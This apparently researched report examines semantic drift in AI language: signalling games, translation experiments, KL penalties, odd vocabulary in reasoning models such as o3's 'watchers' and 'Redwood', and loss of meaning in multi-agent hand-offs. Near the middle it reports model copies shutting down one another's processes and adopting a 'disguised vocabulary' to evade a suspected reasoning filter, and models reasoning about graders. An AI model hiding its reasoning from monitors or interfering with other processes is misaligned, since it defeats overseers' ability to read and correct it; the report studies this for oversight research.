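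A more direct test measured how likely the executors were to build a different type of unit from the one named in a command. The researchers added up this probability across the types of unit named. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained on one set of rules and 1.98 for the multitask one. The researchers did not report a total from before reinforcement learning, so some of these mismatches may have existed before it.

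The most informative case was "swordman", which the executor sometimes treated as "spearman". Spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules, so an executor that misread the command won more games. Training therefore rewarded the misreading, whereas in the signalling game both codes earn the same reward.

### Translating through drifting English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) had already measured this kind of drift in translation. One program translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had learned from human translations. The researchers then trained them together on photograph captions, rewarding the first program according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence. The reward did not require the intermediate sentence to remain English.

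The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures how much of the wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Most of the improvement in German did not require the English to change, since the German score still reached 22.37 when they froze the first program and trained only the second.

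Some of the new English was garbled, with "table" repeated over and over. But one model also used "punk" to mean "child". It did so in 15 of the 35 examples where the human caption contained "child", and the second program correctly produced *Kind*, the German for "child". No training text had associated "punk" with children, so this use must have developed during the two programs' joint training.

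The researchers tried two additions to the reward. The first favoured sentences that were probable according to a separate language model trained on ordinary English. The second favoured sentences that let an image-matching program pick out the right photograph. This is a form of grounding, which means tying words to something outside the text.

| Reward | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
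| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German translation only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With photographs | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With probable English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The last two rows use a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. With one trained on image captions, the combination reached 26.24 in English, close to the original score. Most of the improvement in BLEU came from the reward for probable English, which is unsurprising because BLEU compares wording. Grounding helped preserve meaning, which fluency does not guarantee. In one example, the program rewarded for probable English described an old man "in a jacket", while the one with both rewards kept the detail that the jacket was black. Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk" in the output of the program with both rewards.

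### Copying only what is easy to learn

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that, unlike grounding, doesn't require pictures or some other record of what the words refer to. It borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Learners who hear only a limited number of examples tend to pick up regular patterns and lose irregular ones.

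The method starts with a model that has learned from human text, the student, and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher for reward for a short time.
3. Have the teacher perform the task many times and record its messages.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, but only briefly, and start again.

Seeded iterated learning is meant to let the student pick up what makes the teacher successful without having time to absorb its quirks. In the same translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.32 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level.

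The protection lasted only while the method was running. When ordinary training resumed after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept improving. Rare words also continued to drift. This fits the explanation, since a student that sees few examples of a word has little chance to learn its regular use.

A simpler alternative is to keep mixing human text into the training. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), this preserved the model's English at first but failed abruptly after about 150,000 steps. Around then, the adjustments that would improve the task score began to conflict with those that would keep the model close to the human text. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but left the model worse at predicting human translations. Combining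 the two methods, by mixing human text into the teacher's training, also avoided the collapse, and the model's predictions worsened less.

### The penalty for leaving the original model

The most common safeguard in current language models is a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) describes such penalties as widely used after a model's initial training, especially in reinforcement learning. Training then aims for the highest value of

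reward − β × KL divergence from the earlier model,

where β sets how strong the penalty is. To estimate the divergence, developers take text that the new model has written and average, over its words, the logarithm of how much more probable each word is under the new model than under the old one.

In the signalling game, suppose the original instructor writes "push red" for a triangle 90% of the time, and training reverses this to 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the instructor keeps its original habit, the divergence is zero. Since both codes can earn the same reward, even a small penalty on divergence favours the original.

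But a penalty on what the instructor writes does not control how the executor reads it. In the earlier case, θI starts at 0.3 and θE at 0.6. If the penalty is so strong that the instructor cannot change, the executor's rate of change is fixed at −0.2. θE then falls below 1/2 at time 0.5, slightly earlier than without the penalty, and the executor ends with the meanings reversed. To prevent this, the penalty would have to apply to the executor as well.

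*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested a KL penalty with human listeners. A speaker program described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a listener had to choose the right one. The speaker had first learned to write captions from human examples, then trained for reward alongside a listener program. Without a penalty, it produced strings such as "camping camping". With the penalty, its messages were almost as fluent as the original captions. Their average log probability under a model of ordinary English was −11.75, compared with −442 without the penalty and about −8.6 for the original captions.

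Human listeners benefited much less. They chose correctly 62% of the time without the penalty and 69% with it, when guessing would have given 50%. With messages from the original caption writer, which had no reward training, people chose correctly 78% of the time. The penalty restored fluency, but the messages were still less useful to people than before reward training. One fluent message placed Mike, a character in the scenes, on top of a tent when he was on the ground.

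Lazaridou and colleagues also tried freezing the caption writer and training only a second component that chose among its suggestions. This worked better, with human success of up to 86%, but words could still change meaning, and one version used "tree" to refer to the ground.

In the strictest test, the speaker could choose only from captions that people had written for the correct picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training could also adjust how both programs processed the pictures, the listener program chose correctly 96% of the time and people 88%. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the listener program chose correctly. It had evidently learned a narrower meaning for the sentence, perhaps about the colour of the hat or the brightness of the image. Checking the messages for grammar and truth would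 not have revealed this private meaning.

The speaker and the listener program had trained together, so each could adapt to the other's habits. When the researchers instead used a listener that had learned from human captions and then stayed fixed, human success with the KL-penalised speaker rose from 69% to 75%. A fixed listener rewards the speaker for being understood without the listener adapting to its habits.

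### What recent work on language models adds

The experiments so far used small, specialised networks. Each agent in MiniRTS had fewer than 3 million parameters, while modern language models have billions. Recent research on language models tests some of the same ideas, but it mostly measures performance or readability rather than whether particular words have kept their meanings.

KL penalties have the most direct support. *CatalyticMLLM*, a 2026 paper on a model for materials science, gives preventing "language degradation" as one reason for using them. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trained a model to reason in a new language, using a KL penalty that compared it with an earlier model and periodically replacing that earlier model with a more recent one. Removing both the penalty and the replacements reduced performance substantially. However,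 after each replacement the penalty no longer counts the changes made up to that point, so this kind of penalty limits the speed of drift more than its total extent.

The same paper shows the danger of rewarding form alone. Another model, M-Thinker, correctly answered a mathematics question in Thai, but its reasoning mixed English and Chinese, and the text was barely readable. An automatic language detector still rated the response as Thai with more than 99.999% confidence.

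Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used facts about a game instead of pictures. Their agents played a version of *Among Us*, in which a group must identify a hidden impostor. The researchers rewarded messages that moved the other players' beliefs towards the real impostor, and trained listeners to name the impostor after each message. This doubled the win rate compared with standard reinforcement learning. But the impostor's identity determines only the right answer, so agents could still use words in new ways to reach it. The executor in the signalling game also learned from the right answer, and its meanings still reversed.

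*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on drift. Sullivan and Koller studied models that write out their reasoning before answering and are rewarded only if the final answer is correct. They prove that this training places no upper limit on how far the reasoning can depart from human language, because the reward ignores the reasoning. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does impose a limit.

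They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers much more than changes in what words mean, so the proof doesn't show that words have to change their meanings. The measure is the KL divergence from human language to the model, which is infinite if the model never writes something that a person might. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the divergence on the answers alone is about 0.14. It rises to about 0.60 at 99.99% and is infinite at 100%, even if the model uses every word in its ordinary sense. Training usually penalizes the divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to the reference, which would be only about 0.11 for a model that is always right.

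Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the result, but argue that this still counts as drift. They reason that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that writes the usual human reasoning but gives the right answer must be using that reasoning in a new sense. The model could instead write correct reasoning in ordinary words, which people seldom do on that problem. The proof does not show which will happen, and the researchers have not yet tested it by capping drift in a real training run. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, rewards that kept the English closer to normal improved the German.

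Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, on school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times by rewarding correct answers and five times to imitate human solutions. They then cut the reasoning off at various points and asked other models to guess the answer from what remained, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning of the reward-trained versions was harder to follow, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

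Their explanation is that Qwen could already solve most of the problems. Before training, it gave a correct answer about 61% of the time, counting answers that it followed with more text, and afterwards it scored 79%. Llama went from about 8% to 23%, so it had to learn something new, and its language could change as it learned because training did not reward readable reasoning. Three models are too few to establish this. The comparison was also with versions trained to copy human solutions, so it does not show that reward training made the reasoning harder to follow than it had been before.

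One of Llama's solutions does contain a recognisable change of meaning. The problem is to work out what John pays to have a dog groomed, given a price of $100 and a 30% discount. The reward-trained model labels the $100 "the cost of the dog", subtracts the discount and correctly answers $70. The five reward-trained versions of Llama were also worse at following one another's reasoning than the five imitation-trained versions were. They had started with the same language and come to use it differently, as separate pairs do in a reference game, so another copy of the same model may misinterpret what one of them has written.

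## Words that changed meaning inside reasoning models

The phrase "the cost of the dog" came from a small research model's reasoning. Commercial models also reason in writing, often at much greater length, and engineers call this text the chain of thought. When training rewards only the final answer, the wording of the chain of thought can change freely. Developers read this text to check for cheating and other misbehaviour, so a word that has changed meaning could mislead them.

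### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator"

The most direct evidence concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before any safety training.

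The researchers looked at the model's reasoning in five test scenarios. In one, it plays a repeated game in which it can cooperate or defect. In another, it has to log readings that exceed a required threshold, and might falsify them. The researchers worked out how often the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the scenario, such as a possible grader or monitor. In an invented example, "the scoreboard has me behind" could refer to the score within the game, while "the scoreboard may penalise this answer" would refer to a grader outside it.

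Early checkpoints rarely used the four words. Later ones used them more often, and a larger share of those uses referred to something outside the story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that the same term changed meaning during training.

The rising share is good evidence that the words' use changed, but weaker evidence that their meanings did. Later checkpoints also reasoned more about grading and oversight. "Reward" is the standard technical term for what a model receives in training, so that alone would make it refer to something outside the story more often, even if its meaning stayed the same. "Watchers" is close to its ordinary English meaning. "Aggregator" looks more like a new sense, though a program that combined several graders' scores would also be an aggregator in the usual sense. A stricter test would give early and late checkpoints the same sentence and compare what each took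 the word to refer to.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not report whether people or a language model classified the references, or what happened to unclear cases, of which there were probably many. In the log scenario, the model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", and in another it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. By the end of this training, the researchers sometimes found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. They don't say whether earlier checkpoints distinguished between these words, so the overlap may not be drift.

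### Why the researchers had to read the text

In a September 2025 paper, Schoen and co-authors searched for odd vocabulary by comparing how often each word appeared in reasoning text and in general web text, then picking out the extreme cases. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as common in the reasoning. A ratio that high partly reflects how rare a word is elsewhere. For example, a word that makes up one in ten million words on the web would reach it by making up six in every thousand words of reasoning. The unusual words were more common on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than in tests for deception, so the deception scenarios cannot have been their only cause.

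Counting how often a word appears works well for "overshadow", "disclaim" and "illusions", which o3 sometimes repeated in strings that made no sense. Because a count does not show what a word refers to, the method works badly for "watchers" or "scoreboard", which can appear in a readable sentence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms.

That review shows that such words exist, but not how common they are in o3's vocabulary. The researchers were studying how the model reasoned about oversight, so they were likely to notice new words for graders and to miss equally large changes in words for other things. They also chose the four words after seeing how the model used them, so the words are not a random sample.

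### "Redwood" as a word for any evaluation

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named the wrong evaluator, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not have been mistaken, because it seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Across their five scenarios, the name appeared more often than "OpenAI", and its use varied but generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

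If they are right, the name of an organisation has broadened to cover the kind of work it does. A reader who took "Redwood" literally would then wrongly conclude that the model was confused about who was testing it. But the researchers broke down the uses of "Redwood" by scenario and not by checkpoint, so their figures do not show when the broad use began. The model and its readers may have understood the word differently since before this stretch of training.

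### More goblins, but no new meaning

A word can become much more common without changing its meaning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. With GPT-5.4, staff found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making the word about 78 times as common per response as it was without the setting.

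The cause was a reward that OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion.

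Reused outputs probably helped the habit spread. Rewarded answers sometimes contained a goblin, so the model produced more goblins in later training. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as examples for further training, which made the habit stronger. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 included many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, removed the reward and filtered the data, so the company added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

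OpenAI's figures count words but do not record what each one referred to, so the counts alone would not show whether the models had begun to call every software fault a goblin. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that "goblin" acquired a new meaning, and a reader can understand a "little goblin" in a metaphor without knowing how the model was trained. OpenAI also looked into "frog" and found that most uses were legitimate.

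The case still matters for drift because training on a model's outputs could pass on a new meaning just as it passes on a verbal tic. If one model uses "watchers" to mean graders in its reasoning, a later model trained on that text could learn the usage without being rewarded for it. Oddities shared by two related models may therefore have a single origin.

### Jargon in Claude's reasoning

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and, on rare occasions, passages that were almost completely illegible.

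Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from training, and researchers then reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. The illegible reasoning appeared during long attempts at a few kinds of task. The model started using invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, then usually returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

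The most extreme example comes from a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model began the puzzle in understandable language, but in most of the long attempts its language gradually became incomprehensible. In the published excerpt, "celled" seems to mean that a card has gone into one of the puzzle's spare spaces, and a "seat" seems to be a place where a card can go. Much of the rest is hard to follow.

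The card-puzzle language resembles the shortened labels that partners develop in a reference game, but the writer is also the only reader, so nobody asks for clarification. It develops within one attempt, whereas Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the changes in o3 by comparing checkpoints across training. Anthropic does not report whether the invented terms carry over between attempts or each attempt starts again from ordinary language.

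The same card describes agents changing their wording on purpose. Several copies of Mythos 5 were working on mathematics problems and, because of a faulty set-up, sometimes shared files and other resources. They began shutting down one another's processes. Some wrongly inferred that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Deliberate code is not drift, though someone reading the text later could confuse the two.

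Later cards report on illegible reasoning in general and do not single out jargon in their main findings. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported more illegible reasoning than in Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported slightly more than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. The problem has continued but has not grown steadily worse. These comparisons are weak evidence of drift, because text can be illegible even if no word has changed its meaning, and a sentence about "watchers" can be easy to read and still mislead.

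### Illegible reasoning in 14 models

A broader comparison of 14 models, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), initially suggested that illegible reasoning was common in some of them. Three open models (DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, and Alibaba's QwQ) often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was notably easier to read. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning.

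The study also tested whether the illegible text helped the models answer correctly. Cutting off the reasoning once it became too hard to read lowered accuracy by 53%. This suggests that the models needed more reasoning than the legible part contained, but it does not show that illegible text helped them more than readable text would have.

A later rerun cast doubt on the results for R1. The study's author, who writes online as Jozdien, had used a copy of R1 hosted by an outside company, Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, another pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, ran the same code on a different host, Novita. Both runs used 100 science questions with three attempts at each. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored the reasoning in both, giving higher scores to less legible text.

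| R1's results | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where R1's reasoning was least legible when Targon hosted it, 78% of the answers from Targon were wrong, compared with 48% from Novita. The remaining answers were partly correct. Targon had apparently set the model up badly, and this caused much of what looked like R1's private language.

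Jozdien found this convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The grader had also given some poor scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Jozdien still thinks the models got some use out of their illegible reasoning and suspects, without being confident, that the QwQ results depend less on the host. In a further test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness had very little relationship overall, although they were correlated, positively or negatively, on many individual questions.

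### Is drift the default?

In online discussions of these findings, Schoen has argued that training for correct answers produces semantic drift unless developers prevent it. Schoen does not claim that models invent a new language, and compares the drift to hurried notes on a phone, in a shorthand that has evolved until nobody else could read it. Even this much drift would make it harder for people to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

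The critics, including nostalgebraist, think o3 is unusual. Nostalgebraist sees little evidence about what makes reasoning more or less readable, and thinks readability probably depends on the text a model starts from and on messy details of its training. Another critic expects words like "watchers" to take on slightly more specialised meanings, but considers this far short of a new language. Schoen replies that nobody is claiming there is a new language, and that the changes in o3 go beyond slight specialisation.

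Much of the argument concerns how to interpret the same observations.

| Observation | Schoen's interpretation | The critics' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in o3's reasoning took on new uses before safety training | Training for correct answers was enough to cause drift | This is one model, and its reasoning is stranger than any other company's |
| R1-Zero mixed languages and wrote gibberish, so DeepSeek trained R1 on readable examples | This is what happens without a countermeasure | Even R1-Zero was much more readable than o3 |
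| Claude's reasoning is comparatively readable | Anthropic's training put pressure on the reasoning text, so this is no guide to the default | A readable starting point may be enough to keep later reasoning readable |
| Gemini, Grok and many other models write something close to ordinary English | Outsiders don't know what pressure the developers applied, so this is not evidence either way | If o3's style were the default, another company would probably have arrived at it too |

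The nonsense strings in the released version of o3 are weaker evidence for either side than they first appear. Schoen now attributes the repetition almost entirely to safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model directly on examples of reasoning. Schoen bases the case for drift on earlier checkpoints, which lack those strings. Because this intervention made the text less readable, nostalgebraist cautions against assuming that intervention explains why other models' reasoning is readable.

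The critics also argue that OpenAI's later models should not count as separate evidence. GPT-5 shares some of o3's odd words, but it may have learned them from o3's reasoning. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though its account of the goblins shows that it is possible.

One critic examined shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2, a later open model, to see whether a reward for shorter reasoning had pushed it towards a more efficient language. The model abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. Restoring the full words in one passage reduced it from 92 tokens to 89. The critic concluded that the model was imitating human shorthand. These token counts are good evidence against an invented language that saves space, but they do not rule out drift. A word can change its meaning without making the text shorter, as "push blue" did in the signalling game.

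### Why the available evidence cannot settle it

nostalgebraist objects that Schoen's view seems able to accommodate any result. If a model's reasoning is hard to read, that supports drift by default, and if it is easy to read, the developer must have intervened. The critics' view has a similar weakness, since they can attribute any model's drift to a bad starting point or a poor set-up. Checking either explanation requires knowing what text the model learned from before reinforcement learning, whether its graders saw the reasoning, and whether training penalised length or mixed languages. Companies rarely disclose all of this.

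The two sides also classify the causes differently. Suppose a company trains a new model on readable reasoning from an older one, then rewards only correct answers. Schoen counts the readable examples as a countermeasure, while nostalgebraist counts them as a good starting point. They could agree on every fact about that model and still disagree about whether drift is the default.

Researchers can get around this secrecy by using open models, whose training they can control. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training smaller models derived from R1 on mathematics while varying the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words), the KL penalty and the allowance for length. Several set-ups, especially those with high temperatures, produced accurate models whose reasoning contained nonsensical tokens. This supports both the critics' point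 that the set-up matters and Schoen's point that correct answers do not guarantee readable reasoning, although producing nonsensical tokens is different from giving familiar words new meanings.

A model's starting point may also affect how much it drifts under the same reward, which could explain why Sullivan and Koller found a clear effect in Llama and Gemma but almost none in Qwen. To test Schoen's claim directly, researchers could train copies of several models from different starting points, reward only their answers, and record what each word on a list chosen in advance refers to at each checkpoint.

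## What is lost when agents pass messages on

A word's use can also change without any training, when agents act on a rewritten message without seeing the original. One agent summarises a request, a second works from the summary, and a third works from what the second wrote. Unlike partners in a reference game, the later agents cannot ask the person who chose the word what it meant.

### One instruction and three agents

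Suppose the invented payments firm keeps a shared file of suppliers, in which the officer marks a supplier "verified" only after a phone call. The officer writes to Agent C: "Pay verified suppliers the day they invoice us. Verified means one of us has phoned them on a number we already had." Agent C passes the instruction to Agent D, which passes it to Agent E. D and E each see only the message sent to them.

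| Step | What the agent writes or does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent C summarises | "Pay verified suppliers the same day. Verified means staff have phoned them." | A qualifier disappears: the firm must already have had the number |
| Agent D shortens the summary | "Verified suppliers: pay same day." | The definition disappears |
| Agent E pays an invoice | It pays a supplier that nobody has phoned, because the company's details match a public register | A default reading fills the gap |
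| Agent E updates the shared file | It marks 40 more suppliers "verified" after checking the register | The label now covers different cases |

Only the last step is semantic drift. Agents C and D lost content that matters, because a thief who sends a false invoice can put a false phone number on it, but neither agent applied "verified" to a new kind of supplier. Agent E then misread the word, though reasonably, since "verified" often means a match with an official record. E may always have read it that way, in which case its disagreement with the officer was a long-standing mismatch rather than drift. The firm's use of the label in its file did drift, because until then every supplier marked "verified" had received a call.

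Showing E the original instruction before the last step would have solved the problem. (E could also have looked the word up if the firm kept its definitions in an ontology, a formal list of concepts.) After that step, someone also has to find and correct 40 entries that look just like the others.

Qualifiers disappear in real rewriting too. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a sentence in a radiology report that gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. When Qwen3, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence, it attributed the space to the disease.

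### A 97% chance at each hand-off

In the simplest model of a chain, each hand-off has the same chance of preserving a distinction, say 0.97, independently of the others. The distinction then survives n hand-offs with probability 0.97ⁿ, which is about 0.74 after ten hand-offs and just under one half after 23.

The assumption that errors are independent fails because language models tend to fall back on the same default readings, which makes some distinctions much more likely to be lost than others. In an extreme case, 97 out of 100 distinctions match those defaults and always survive, while the other three are always lost. Then 97 distinctions remain after the first hand-off and still remain after the tenth, whereas independent errors at the same 3% rate would leave about 74 after ten.

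Although this average is better, the losses are harder to detect. Suppose the firm sends its instruction down three chains of ten agents and compares the results. If errors are independent, all three chains would lose the same distinction only about 2% of the time (0.26³), so comparing them would usually expose the loss. If the chains share a default reading, all three lose the distinction, and their agreement makes it look as if the instruction arrived intact.

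For *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote short briefs that each contained 12 invented facts, such as a deadline, a budget and the name of a task's owner. A model passed each brief on six times, each time seeing only the previous message and following an instruction to reissue everything in it. When DeepSeek V4 Flash rewrote the briefs as lists of labelled values, about 97.3% of the facts survived the first step, and about 97.3% still remained after the sixth. If every step had lost as much as the first, only 85% would have remained. Nearly all the loss came from converting the original prose into a list.

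A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept losing facts and retained 61% to 82% of them after six steps, depending on the format. Using this model, Zeng also replaced the owner's name with a wrong one after the third step. The wrong name was still there after the sixth step in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Faithful copying therefore preserves mistakes as well as correct facts, and it would also preserve a default reading once an agent has written it down.

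### Language models playing the telephone game

Psychologists call a sequence like this a transmission chain, and have run them with people since Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932. Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran chains with a language model in 2023, but later studies build on the version that Perez, Kovač and colleagues described in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). They gave 20 human-written texts to six models, all now several generations old, and ran each chain for 50 steps. Every agent in a chain had the same task, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

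The researchers looked for attractors, values that texts approach wherever they start. They fitted a straight line to each set of chains:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings texts closer to an attractor at I/(1 − s), and the researchers define the strength of its pull as 1 − s. For example, suppose reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with I = 8 and s = 0.2. After 50 steps, a text that starts at 20 reaches 12, and one that starts at 5 reaches 9. After another 50 steps, they reach 10.4 and 9.8, approaching the attractor at 10.

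Perez and colleagues found attractors for all four properties they measured: toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. None of these properties measures what a word means. The attractors were weakest when agents had to preserve the meaning and strongest when they could continue the text freely. The direction of change also depended on the model; for instance, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

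*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether facts survive when models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 translated the story through Thai, and by the tenth round a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth the money went to a small car. Texts changed much less when translated through French, and stricter instructions or less random word choice also helped. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so larger ones might do much better.

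Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, provide the best evidence that errors are not independent. They ran chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3 Flash, asking each agent to "share the important parts" with the next. Of the 26 marked details in a news article, about nine remained after 20 steps and about nine after 100. If details had kept disappearing at the initial rate, almost none would have remained. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedges, such as the warning that a budget was "likely to increase", disappeared within one step.

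They also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but wording that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, they scored around 4.4, with only 0.6 points between the highest and lowest. Independent errors with no preferred direction would not have brought the scores together. However, all the chains used the same model, and the attractors that Perez and colleagues found differed between models. Comparing chains that run on different companies' models might therefore expose some losses that copies of one model share.

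People who read the final versions from such chains rated them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts correctly.

Belem and colleagues studied how paraphrasing changes the certainty of single sentences. They used GPT-5.4 mini to judge which of two versions sounded more certain, after checking its judgements against those of 129 people. It matched the group's average opinion better than a typical member did, although people agreed with one another only weakly. Most of the five models they tested raised the certainty of a sentence 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. With sentences from radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of raising certainty, the figure after five would have been 67%. The researchers chose only half of the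 sentences because they expressed uncertainty, so many of the rest probably had little certainty left to gain.

This upward tendency is compatible with the convergence that Ghafouri and Ferrara found. Scientific and medical writing is often cautious, so a pull towards moderate confidence would usually make it sound more certain. Informal hedges may be especially likely to be lost. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that compressing the transcripts of Japanese videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones held steady or increased.

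The difference between these losses and Zeng's nearly perfect chains seems to come from the instructions. Zeng asked agents to pass on everything, while Ghafouri and Ferrara let each agent decide what was important. Zeng concludes that a chain loses much of its content only if the model is weak or is asked to transform the message. Summarising transforms the message, and a summary might leave out a detail like the officer's definition of "verified".

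### From product report to advertisement

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a chain of agents with different jobs. An "engineer" wrote an interpretation of a technical report on a product, an "advertising designer" turned the interpretation into an advertisement, and a "product manager" polished the draft. Only the engineer saw the report, and none had instructions to guard against changes in meaning. GPT-5 then scored the advertisement against the report.

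| Score | Difference from the report |
|---|---|
| 1 | None: the facts match |
| 2–3 | Mild exaggeration, such as "fast" becoming "extremely fast" |
| 4–6 | Missing constraints, such as calling a device "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools |
| 7–8 | Severe inaccuracies, such as promising everyone a 15-hour battery life that came from laboratory tests |
| 9–10 | Claims with no source in the report |

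The researchers ran the chain three times for each of five products. The products' average scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Of the 61 errors they classified, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, three were misrepresentations and two were fabrications.

GPT-5 could see both texts, so its scores are reasonable evidence that the advertisements departed from the reports, but they do not establish that the hand-offs caused this. No agent in the experiment wrote an advertisement from the full report, and such an agent might have exaggerated just as much, since advertisements often do. A single score for the finished text also does not show which agent dropped a constraint. The averages call for caution too, because the scale only ranks kinds of error, so the step from an omission to an inaccuracy may not equal the step from an inaccuracy to an invention.

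The judge may also share the agents' default readings. If GPT-5, like the designer, takes "waterproof" to include seawater, it will miss the error. Comparing its scores with human scores, as Belem and colleagues did with their judge, would help check for this.

Huang and colleagues call their result semantic drift, which they define as any difference between what the first message meant and how the last agent interprets the final one. In this report's terms, most of that difference is loss of content rather than drift. It would become drift if the company's agents started labelling other pool-only devices "beach-ready" in a catalogue where that label had always meant safe in seawater.

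### When an agent summarises its own notes

A single agent can form a chain of hand-offs with itself. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long job has to condense older material. In a common design, the agent keeps a running summary and updates it by rewriting the last version without returning to the original record, so each update is another hand-off.

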